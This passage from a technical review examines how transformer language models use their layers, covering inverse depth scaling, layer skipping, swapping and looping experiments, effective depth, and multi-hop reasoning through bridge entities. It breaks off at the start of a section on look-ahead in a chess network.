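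They also found that updates were nearly perpendicular to the state throughout. This is compatible with refinement, because a correction can be perpendicular to the state. If the state is (10, 0) and the best estimate is (10, 1), the update (0, 1) corrects it exactly. The angle between update and state therefore doesn't show whether the update is a correction or new information.

### Loss falls as one over depth

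Comparing models of different depths is another way to find out what extra layers do. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, set out three possibilities, each of which predicts a different pattern. In composition, each layer builds something new from the results below it. In smooth dynamics, the layers take small steps along a continuous path, as in Euler's method. In averaging, many layers estimate the same thing with different errors, which partly cancel out.

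| Account | Updates in a deeper model | Neighbouring updates | Depth-related loss with ℓ layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Lower layers stay the same, and new ones come on top | No clear prediction | Depends on the data |
| Smooth dynamics | Each turns the state less | Point in similar directions | 1/ℓ³ after full training |
| Averaging | Each turns the state less | Only weakly related | 1/ℓ |

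The last column follows from how errors add up. With ℓ layers, each Euler step has length 1/ℓ and an error of about 1/ℓ². If the errors are independent, their total is about √ℓ times one error, or 1/ℓ^1.5. The loss grows with the square of the total error, so this part of the loss shrinks as 1/ℓ³, and doubling the depth should cut it to an eighth. In averaging, each layer contributes an error of about 1/ℓ, which makes the total about 1/√ℓ and the loss about 1/ℓ, so doubling the depth halves it.

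Liu and colleagues estimated the exponent using 203 results from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. They fitted the loss as a constant plus separate terms for width, depth and training data. The depth term fell as 1/ℓ^(1.2 ± 0.3). Leaving the first and last layers out of the count gave an exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2. Both are close to 1 and far from 3. The fit assumes that width and depth contribute separately, and the Chinchilla models generally got wider as they got deeper, which makes the two effects harder to tell apart.

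### Telling the three accounts apart

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each layer rotates the hidden state. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers rotated it by almost 90 degrees, while the middle layers rotated it by smaller angles that were similar to one another. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers' rotations were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This is evidence against the idea that each additional layer adds a new level of abstraction.

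Small turns can add up to a large change in the hidden state's direction. According to Liu and colleagues, the state typically turns about 26 degrees at each middle layer. If 22 such turns go in unrelated directions, the state ends up about 84 degrees from where it started, nearly perpendicular to its original direction.

Neighbouring updates pointed in only weakly related directions, which fits averaging better than smooth dynamics. To see what each explanation looks like in cases where the correct one is known, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks without attention, with 6 to 48 layers, to imitate a 128-layer "teacher". The teacher had either the same weights in every layer, which makes the hidden state's path smooth, or independent random weights in each layer, which makes the path jagged.

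Students of the jagged teachers had exponents close to 1. Their updates also resembled those of the language models, with even turns in weakly related directions. Students of the smooth teachers reached an exponent of 3 after enough training. Liu and colleagues then gave each student layer an extra intermediate calculation, which makes a step along a smooth path more accurate. The exponent rose to about 4 with smooth teachers and stayed near 1 with jagged ones.

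But students of smooth teachers also had exponents near 1 early in training, because each layer's remaining training error then mattered more than the length of its step. When the teacher gave almost all the probability to a few outputs, training was so slow that the exponent stayed low throughout. Language models often have to learn such sharply peaked predictions, so an exponent of 1 could mean smooth dynamics with incomplete training. The update directions don't fully settle the question either, because they were more alike in students of smooth teachers but still far from parallel.

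The evidence against composition is even weaker because none of the toy teachers had a hierarchical task. Liu and colleagues expected a compositional model to stop updating simple inputs early, but a layer might keep changing a state to store information for later tokens. They reject only the idea that each additional layer handles its own level of abstraction. Layers may still form groups with different functions and average their errors within each group.

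They illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia-12B should complete with "Seattle". They disrupted the words "The Space Needle" and then restored single states from an undisturbed run. Recovery depended on two groups of layers, an earlier one at the tokens of the landmark's name and a later one at "downtown". This looks like two steps, each spread over several layers, but the evidence comes from only one prompt. The smaller Pythia models they tried gave "Seattle" too little probability for the test to work.

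### Why layers might average

In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked why layers would behave so similarly. They trained small attention models to find the two examples in a prompt most similar to a query and average their labels. With linear attention, extra layers stopped helping after the first one or two. With softmax attention, which can focus on a few relevant tokens, the loss kept falling in inverse proportion to depth.

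In this model, each layer makes its own prediction from the same examples, and the output is the average. The loss with L layers is therefore exactly

loss = C + (A − C)/L

where A is the average loss of a single layer's prediction and C is the part that comes from errors the layers share. If A is 5 and C is 1, the loss is 5 with one layer, 3 with two, 2 with four and 1.5 with eight, but it never falls below 1.

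Peng and colleagues built averaging into this model by keeping the examples fixed from layer to layer, so it shows how averaging would work but not whether language models do it. They saw similar scaling when they let the layers update the examples, but they had no full theory for that case and did not test ordinary text.

Averaging also differs from refinement in the strict sense, because no layer needs the result of an earlier one. Peng and colleagues suggest that a looped transformer might keep the benefits with fewer weights. In their simplest model, however, a loop would apply the same weights to the same examples and make the same error each time, so A would equal C and the average would be no better than a single prediction. A loop can improve its answer only if its changing state makes each pass different from the last.

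## Removing, reordering and repeating layers

Researchers test whether a trained model depends on a particular layer, or on that layer's position, by changing the stack of layers and running the model without further training. Measuring hidden states doesn't show this. They skip a layer so that the residual stream passes it unchanged, swap it with a neighbour, or run it again. These changes should do little harm if the layers refine one shared estimate, but a lot if each layer carries out a distinct step on the result of the last.

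Two stacks of three layers that both turn 0 into 7 illustrate the difference. In one stack, every layer moves the state halfway to 8. In the other, the first layer adds 4, the second doubles the state and the third subtracts 1.

| Change | Result with three refining layers | Result with three distinct steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Skip the second layer | 6 | 3 |
| Swap the first two layers | 7 | 3 |
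| Run the second layer twice | 7.5 | 15 |

Repeating a layer is the most telling test, because under refinement an extra pass should bring the result closer to its target. Skipping or swapping layers can be harmless for other reasons. If one layer adds 4 and another adds 3, and neither uses the other's result, their order doesn't matter, even though neither is refining anything. A layer may also do nothing on the text the researchers chose. And if a residual network is an ensemble of short paths, it should survive the loss of a layer as well as a network that refines.

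### Skipping and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 language models from five families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they skipped each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, one change at a time. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. That range must leave out the first layer, because skipping or swapping it ruined every model. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though not in GPT-2.

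Swapping two layers in the middle of the stack did less harm than skipping one, so these layers contribute something but can do it in either order. The losses are still not negligible. A 24-layer model can lose more than 4% of its accuracy when one layer, about 4% of the stack, is removed.

Ordinary text may also be a lenient test. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that earlier studies of this kind all found mathematics to be an exception. For instance, when Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, its score on a broad exam-style test barely changed, but its performance on mathematical problems fell.

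Lad and colleagues also examined the updates that swapped layers wrote in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the first half of the stack, after the earliest layers, a feed-forward part that ran one place too early wrote an update more like that of the layer it replaced than like its own usual one. Its position affected the update more than its weights did, as one would expect if neighbouring layers share a job. In the second half, each feed-forward part wrote much the same update wherever it ran, and that update had little in common with its neighbours'. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a change from refinement to more specialized work.

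### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages, which would explain why the first and last layers are so sensitive and the middle layers are not.

| Stage | Position | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join fragments and neighbouring words into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Work out what the words mean in context | Word senses become easy to decode, but the next token does not |
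| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn these features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens take over |

For the first stage, they found an attention head in Pythia 2.8B that collects information from the earlier fragments of a long word, such as "refurbishments", at its last fragment. For the second, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's states to tell whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. These classifiers were most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions.

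For the third stage, they selected 32 neurons that promote or suppress tokens ending in "-ing" and tried to predict from their activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of promoting neurons predicted this better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This fits the idea that many weak contributions add up to a good prediction. Neurons that promote tokens were most common at about 85% of the model's depth, after which neurons that suppress them were more numerous.

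The four stages combine both accounts of depth, because the stages have to come in order but layers within a stage overlap. Their order is better supported than their number, since Lombardo and colleagues distinguish three phases and Gupta and colleagues two. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

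### When later layers make up for a missing one

In the first of the two example stacks, the layers add 4, 2 and 1 to the state. Skipping any one of them lowers the result by exactly 1, because the later layers make up the rest of the loss. Without the second layer, for instance, the third starts further from 8 and adds 2 instead of 1. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Because of it, a small loss after a skip is a poor measure of how much the layer normally contributes. Someone who tested these layers one at a time would conclude that they contribute equally and add 3 in total, when they actually add 7.

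McGrath and colleagues described self-repair in language models in 2023, calling it the "hydra effect", and Rushing and Nanda studied it further in 2024. Researchers often cite self-repair as evidence for iterative inference, because a layer that moves the state towards a target will automatically correct earlier layers' errors. But robustness to skipping layers can also come from redundancy, in which several layers write the same information whether or not one of them is missing. Normalization can add to this robustness, because a state that lacks one update is usually shorter, so later updates of the same length change its direction more.

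Rezaei Balef and colleagues looked for self-repair in their six models for tables of data. They trained a separate readout for each layer, skipped one layer at a time and measured accuracy after every later layer. Skipping a middle or late layer often lowered accuracy at first, but the following layers then restored it, most clearly in a model called TabPFN(v2). Accuracy did not recover in this way when they skipped the first layer.

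This pattern shows that the skipped layer did something, but it doesn't prove that later layers responded to the gap. They might have supplied the missing information even without the skip. Settling this requires comparing the later layers' updates with and without the skip.

### How much each layer changes the stream

Csordás and colleagues made that comparison. Most of their experiments ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. They repeated the main experiments on other Llama and Qwen models.

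Csordás and colleagues began by dividing the length of each layer's update by the length of the state it is added to. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the stack, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The updates got longer, but the state grew faster. They suggest that this is partly because the usual training penalty on large weights makes it harder for late layers to produce updates long enough to keep up.

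The direction of the updates changed at the same point. The cosine between a layer's update and the current state is positive when the layer mostly strengthens what the stream already holds, negative when it erases some of it, and near zero when it adds something unrelated. After a few early layers with positive values, the remaining layers in the first half tended to erase existing content, while those in the second half tended to strengthen it. The cosine can miss new content, because when a layer erases one feature and writes another in an unrelated direction, only the erasing affects the sign.

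They then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the update of each later layer changed:

change = |new update − old update| / |old update|

If a later layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) after the skip, the change is 1/5, or 0.2. They kept the largest value across all positions and problems, so that a layer that rarely matters would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed many later updates a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed later updates much less but affected the model's output about as strongly. The layers in the second half are therefore necessary, but they mostly don't use one another's results.

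Csordás and colleagues describe this work as refining the final probabilities, but it differs from refinement in the example stack, where the third layer's update doubles, a change of 1, if the second layer is missing. The late layers' updates hardly change when a neighbouring layer is missing, so they can't be correcting much of that layer's error. Strong self-repair therefore also seems unlikely in the second half of this model. The late layers look more like separate contributors to a sum, which agrees with what Lad and colleagues saw when they swapped late feed-forward parts.

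In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. The architecture partly explains this, because a state can influence later tokens only through the layers above it. But a layer just past the middle of Llama 3.1 70B still has almost 40 layers above it, and the effect fell abruptly around the middle rather than gradually. The late layers seem to work almost entirely on the current token.

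Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, appears to use all its layers. Its early layers seemed to work independently of one another and to build up information that the model used only from about layer 40 onwards, when a single layer drew on the results of most earlier ones.

To find layers that directly build on each other, Csordás and colleagues also removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer and left everything else unchanged. The layers in between can't compensate for this removal, so self-repair doesn't hide the connection. Most pairs of layers were only weakly linked, but a few were strongly linked, including some far apart in the stack.

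### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that solves a problem step by step within one forward pass should use more of its layers for longer problems. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern in single examples and in averages, and did not find it.

The single-example tests replaced one token's state after a given layer with an average state from other problems, and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. This shows how far into the stack the model still needs information from that token. In a calculation with several operations, the numbers used last should stay important for longest. But in Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the stack, and then none of them did. The result was less clear for a question that combines two facts, but the second half of the model again did little.

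For the averages, they calculated a depth score, the mean layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens:

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. If layers 1 to 4 have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If all four effects are equal, it is 2.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts that a question combined. The test used 20 examples for each level.

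This is evidence against a model that uses one layer, or a fixed group of layers, for each step of a problem, but it is weaker evidence against multi-step computation in general. A model that merges steps in pairs needs only one more round for four steps than for two, and such a small shift could easily disappear in an average over 80 layers. The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it misses steps that the model completes at the last position. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't explain how the models solve these problems. Researchers using other methods have found signs of successive steps in particular cases.

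They also found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic can learn to use depth differently, with later steps of a calculation occupying later layers. The tendency was stronger when the models had to learn to predict only the answer, not the question, and strongest in a model that shares its weights across layers. They judged this by eye from four examples. Training Llama 3.2 3B further on the same kind of problem barely changed how it used its layers.

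### Deeper models as stretched versions of shallow ones

A deeper model could use its extra layers for computations that a shallower one has too few layers to perform. To test this, Csordás and colleagues compared two independently trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pairing of a layer from the small model with a layer from the large one, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's state from the small model's state, and measured the error.

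A state in the large model was easiest to predict from the state at the same relative depth in the small one. Layer 24 of 48, for example, would best match about layer 14 of 28. If the large model did everything the small one does and then added new steps, its first 28 layers should have matched the small model's layers one by one. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers and takes smaller steps.

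Both models start from the same text and end by predicting the same next token, so only the correspondence between their middle layers is informative. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which also differ in width. The best map can still leave a large error, and new computations could be part of what it fails to predict.

Extra layers can still be useful. Among 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted test scores even after they controlled for width. The reason may be that smaller steps are more accurate, which fits the slow, steady gains Liu and colleagues found when they fitted loss against depth.

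### Measuring effective depth

Csordás and colleagues mostly compared plots, but Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured where Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters stop building features and start refining their predictions. They used three criteria for this transition: the average cosine similarity between update and state turns positive, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum, or the top five tokens of those two predictions first overlap by more than 30%. The table gives the transition point under each criterion as a share of all layers, for the instruction-tuned versions on school mathematics.

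| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halved | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share stays about the same as models grow, so larger models also have more layers that only refine. The share is most stable by the cosine criterion. By the other two criteria, the smallest model has a lower share than the rest, even though it has as many layers as the 7B model.

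Estimates of effective depth depend more on the choice of criterion than on the size of the model. The 14B model's effective depth is about 33, 42 or 46 layers, depending on the criterion. None of the three criteria measures whether later layers depend on earlier results, which is what effective depth should mean. The model's prediction also begins to resemble the final one only after 96% of the layers, which is hard to reconcile with an idle second half.

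Comparisons between tasks and between types of training are more useful, because they use the same criterion throughout. By the cosine criterion, the effective depth of the basic 14B model was 58% on everyday text, 65% on school mathematics and 65% on competition mathematics. For a version that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought, it was 56%, 65% and 65%. Such training apparently improves reasoning without making the model compute more deeply for each token. Hu and colleagues admit that their measures are somewhat unstable. By the divergence criterion, for example, the effective depth of the smallest reasoning model was 7% on school mathematics and 89% on competition problems.

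### The same architecture with different training

Late layers might contribute little because of how transformers are built or because of how developers train them. A training method called MIDAS helps to separate the two explanations. MIDAS trains a shallow model for a while, copies a block of layers from the middle, inserts the copy next to the original and continues training. After several rounds, the model has the same architecture as one trained at full depth from the start. The copied layers are free to change, but *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024), which introduced MIDAS, reports that in an earlier version of the method, the copies and originals still had very similar weights at the end of training.

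Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, grew models with 1.7 billion parameters from 4 to 24 layers, four at a time. They used both MIDAS and their own variant, LIDAS, which copies the four layers around the exact middle. All the models, including one trained at full depth from the start, predicted held-out text about equally well. But the grown ones did better on two kinds of reasoning test, with LIDAS ahead:

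| Training | Math word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full depth throughout | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| Grown with MIDAS | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| Grown with LIDAS | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The simple tasks include tracing a variable through a list of assignments, such as "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?". Kapl and colleagues applied the tuned lens to one of these tasks and found that the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, especially on mathematics. The architecture therefore does not make weak late layers inevitable. The gains in performance are less certain than the change in depth use, since MIDAS did slightly worse than ordinary training on the simple tasks in a smaller, 360-million-parameter model.

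Kapl and colleagues also tried LN-Scaling, which counteracts the growth of the state by scaling down the normalized input of deeper layers. The depth score fell, and the model reached its best accuracy even earlier in the stack. This suggests that the growth of the state is not the only thing keeping late layers from contributing.

Kapl and colleagues found that the effect of swapping layers depends on how many are moved at once. Swapping two single layers did little harm to any of the models, except near the input. When they swapped blocks of two or four layers, the ordinary model's accuracy fell quickly, while the MIDAS model's fell much less. With blocks of eight, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, but the MIDAS model still did. Swapping single neighbouring layers, as Lad and colleagues did, would not have revealed this difference.

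Reversing the order of four neighbouring layers hurt the grown models far more than swapping whole blocks. The layers within a block had different roles, which repeated in the next block. The second layer produced information that the third relied on heavily, and the third also drew on nearly everything before it. These models seem to repeat a short procedure of distinct steps several times, so refinement and composition can occur in the same stack at different scales.

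### Running trained layers again

A layer that refines an estimate should still be useful when it runs a second time. Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a group of five neighbouring layers twice before moving on to the next. When the group came from the second half of the stack, the model's predictions became more concentrated on a few tokens. More concentrated predictions are not necessarily better, since doubling every token's score would also concentrate them without changing the tokens' ranking. But some Qwen models also did better on a test of everyday reasoning when the repeated layers were 80–90% of the way through the stack.

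Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, ran groups of layers in a loop, feeding the output of each group's last layer back into its first. They tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They tried every possible group with three loops. Every version was less accurate than the original model, and some did little better than chance. Lys and colleagues suggest that the loop produces states unlike any the layers received during training.

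They averaged the results of the loops with the state from the normal run to keep the state closer to familiar ones. If the normal state is 10 and one more loop turns it into 14, the model continues with 12. Looping the best group, near the middle of the stack, raised accuracy on the pronoun test from 68.75% to 69.53%. They had chosen the group using this same test, so that gain is probably too high. On GSM8K, which they did not use to choose the group, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.0%.

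Both gains are smaller than the listed error of about 1.2 to 1.3 points, as are nearly all the others. The errors may overstate the uncertainty, because the looped and normal versions answered the same questions. Averaging raised accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons for the two Gemma models, but in only two of five for Llama 3 8B. Lys and colleagues also replaced the effect of the loops with random noise of the same size, which usually left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. The loops therefore seem to push the state in a somewhat useful direction in Gemma, but the benefit is very small, and averaging keeps the model close to what it would have computed without them.

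Later work has gained a little more by choosing the loop more carefully. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) uses a language model to write and revise short programs that determine which layers repeat and how their results enter the state. The best program for Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on 4,145 mostly scientific questions from 63.81% to 65.48%, or about 69 more correct answers, without changing the model's weights. According to the same paper, an earlier method succeeded where plain repetition failed because it damped the updates, so that each pass moved the state only part of the way. This would be expected if a layer's update points in a useful direction but has the right length for only one application.

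Rezaei Balef and colleagues found similar results in the six tabular models. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of them, and skipping middle and late layers made little or no difference in most. But the tabular models were more sensitive than language models to swapping layers, so some of their layers may have adapted to a particular place in the stack.

Much larger gains came from a model whose training had already made its blocks alike. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) repeated a middle block of a depth-grown model that had never been looped during training. Accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks as much as doubled. Each middle block in such a model began as a copy of another, so its output probably resembles the input it can process. Gemma 2's layers did not begin as copies, and plain repetition made that model worse every time.

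## Whether layers carry out successive steps of a problem

Skipping or repeating a layer shows how much a model depends on it, but not what the layer computes. The main alternative to refinement is composition, in which later layers build on intermediate results from earlier ones. Researchers often test for composition with prompts that combine two facts, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model can reach "Austin" in two lookups, or hops, by first retrieving that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, is called the bridge entity.

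A model that correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may not have identified Texas first. Its training text may have linked Dallas directly to Austin, or "Austin" may just be a likely word after "Dallas" and "capital". Showing that the model took both steps requires finding a representation of Texas inside it and showing that the answer depends on that representation.

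### Exchanging vectors between two runs

Activation patching tests what the answer depends on. Suppose a model answers "Sacramento" when the prompt names Oakland, a Californian city, instead of Dallas. A researcher runs the Dallas prompt again, but replaces the vector at one position after one layer with the corresponding vector from the Oakland run, and lets the remaining layers continue as usual. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", that vector carried information that the answer depends on.

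The position where patching changes the answer depends on the layer. Before the first layer, patching the vector at "Dallas" has the same effect as changing the word. After a high enough layer, the last position already has the information needed for the answer, so patching at "Dallas" has no effect, but patching at the last position still changes the answer. Patching at every layer therefore shows roughly when the information moves. But patching replaces the whole vector, so it can't show whether the vector represented Texas or still only Dallas.

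### Tracing the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate a vector's contents. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute, made of millions of "features", for the model's feed-forward parts. Only a few hundred are active on any token, and many have a recognizable subject, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature adds to every later one and to the scores of possible next tokens. They keep the most influential features and connections, and group related features by hand.

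In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals, and these combined with the Texas features to promote "Austin".

This diagram describes the substitute, so the researchers then tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, Haiku gave words that weren't capitals. In the most telling test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the Oakland prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still said Dallas,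 which a model that had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin would not do.

The diagram also contained direct positive connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so Haiku seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps. The swap doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. Some swaps required stronger activation, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

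Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they explain only a small part of what the model does. The substitute for Haiku's feed-forward parts has a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that replacing the original parts with such a substitute left the next token unchanged on only about half of the test prompts. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a position draws on one word rather than another.

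This substitute can also hide refinement, because a single feature can write to many layers at once, which merges repeated work into one step. One prompt paired Zagreb with Croatia and asked for Copenhagen's counterpart. A version with separate features for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the standard version reduced them all to features in the first layer. The standard version also hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept strengthening each other. The Haiku result is still good evidence of composition, but the layers could also be refining "Texas" and "Austin" in ways that the diagram leaves out.

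### When the second hop comes too late

Earlier studies had found the second hop harder to detect. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts, such as one about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". They applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase describing the singer. Replacing a different song or relation in the prompt with the right one raised the score of the intermediate answer, here Stevie Wonder, in about 70% of cases.

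For the second hop, they intervened to raise that score further and checked whether the model's predictions became more like those for a direct question about Stevie Wonder's mother. This happened in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But the two effects coincided about as often as they would if unrelated, since 70% of 60% is 42%. Results also varied widely by type of question, with up to 23% of the 52 types showing the full pattern more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

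Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed a reason for the weak second hop. They first removed questions that a model could answer without the song or without the relation, to exclude some shortcuts. To read a vector, they copied it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what it represented. The table shows the average layer at which this method first found each entity when the model answered correctly.

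| Model | Layers | Bridge entity found | Answer found | Failures repaired by back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |

The bridge entity came first on average, as composition predicts. The exact layers are less certain, because the copied vector passes through more layers in the separate prompt, and those layers may compute something the original run had not yet.

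Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. In four of their six models, the bridge entity appeared at a later layer when the model failed than when it succeeded, though in one of the four the difference was only 0.2 layers. They suggest that by the time the model has found the bridge entity, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact it needs.

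To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position and continued the computation from there. This "back-patching" repaired 32% to 66% of the failures across all six models and both positions they tried. The table gives the results for the last position.

These figures show what is possible with the best choice of layers. A failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the correct answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some repairs may be luck. Back-patching also resembles running a group of layers twice, which made Gemma 2 2B worse when Lys and colleagues used the same group for every question. Still, back-patching adds no new facts to the model, so the repairs indicate that earlier layers could often carry out the missing step.

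### Facts that a model has to store twice

This failure depends on the layers having separate weights. Suppose a model stores the capital of Texas in layers 5 to 10 but works out only at layer 12 that Dallas is in Texas. It can answer a direct question about the capital of Texas, because "Texas" is available from the first layer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it still has many layers left after working out "Texas", but none of them stores the capital. If the model ran the same layers again, it could retrieve the capital on the next pass.

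Biran and colleagues found that even when LLaMA 3 70B failed, the bridge entity appeared at about layer 29 of 80 on average. More than half of the layers remained, so a simple shortage of layers probably doesn't explain the failures. The remaining layers may instead have been unable to carry out the next step.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes a small trained model that solved the problem by storing some facts twice. The lower layers stored all the facts, and the upper layers stored a second copy of only those used as a second hop in training, because training did not require copies of the others. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites work by Johnston and Belrose that reaches a similar conclusion from the storage capacity of models, and notes that chain of thought avoids the extra copy. Once the model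 has written "Texas", the word enters the first layer in the next forward pass, so the model can use the facts stored in its lower layers for the second hop.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about invented entities, together with two-hop questions that used only 95% of those facts. The model learned the other 5% only as single facts. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions even when the first hop was one of these isolated facts, but it kept failing when the second hop was one.

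By layer 5, the model had usually retrieved the bridge entity. On single-fact questions, it had retrieved the final answer by the same layer, so the upper layers only had to convert that answer into an output. A linear map could imitate this conversion almost perfectly. On two-hop questions, the upper layers had to look up a second fact, and they had never learned to do this for the isolated facts.

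Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers further on the isolated facts, with vectors instead of tokens as input. The model then did much better on the questions it had failed, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers also largely repaired the failure. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes another remedy, "back-attention", which lets lower layers use higher-layer results from other positions.

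Models do not quickly learn to answer two-hop questions from ordinary training on large amounts of text. In tests reported in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models guessed almost at random on a simple two-hop question about birth years. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and it mostly vanished when 500 tokens of background text were added. According to the paper, larger models with more training may well do better.

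### Answers that appear before the steps

If a model solves a multi-hop question one hop at a time, the intermediate entities should appear in order across its layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this order in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using the same reading method as Biran and colleagues. They found it for two-hop questions, but often not for longer chains. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at the last token around layer 4, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject of the question around layer 6.

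Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers retrieve many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in the upper layers selects the relevant one. This is closer to choosing among candidates than to working through successive steps. For example, when a question asks for the capital of some country, the lower layers can retrieve likely capitals before the model has identified the country.

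But a model may not use an answer that appears early. When Liu and colleagues disturbed the lower layers at the last few tokens, the effect was strong in GPT-J but much weaker in Llama 3 8B, where disturbing the subject tokens had more effect. The early answer may therefore be a side effect in Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, while in GPT-J it looks more like a shortcut that helps determine the output.

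Models can also use shortcuts on longer questions. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped models trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to solve chains of 80, but activation patching showed that their answers depended mostly on the last few relations in the chain.

### Looking ahead in chess

In chess, an intermediate result can be a future move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero without its search program. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight sacrifice works only because of the rook move. If the network takes the rook move into account, its choice of the knight move should depend on information at h4, even though nothing has moved there yet.

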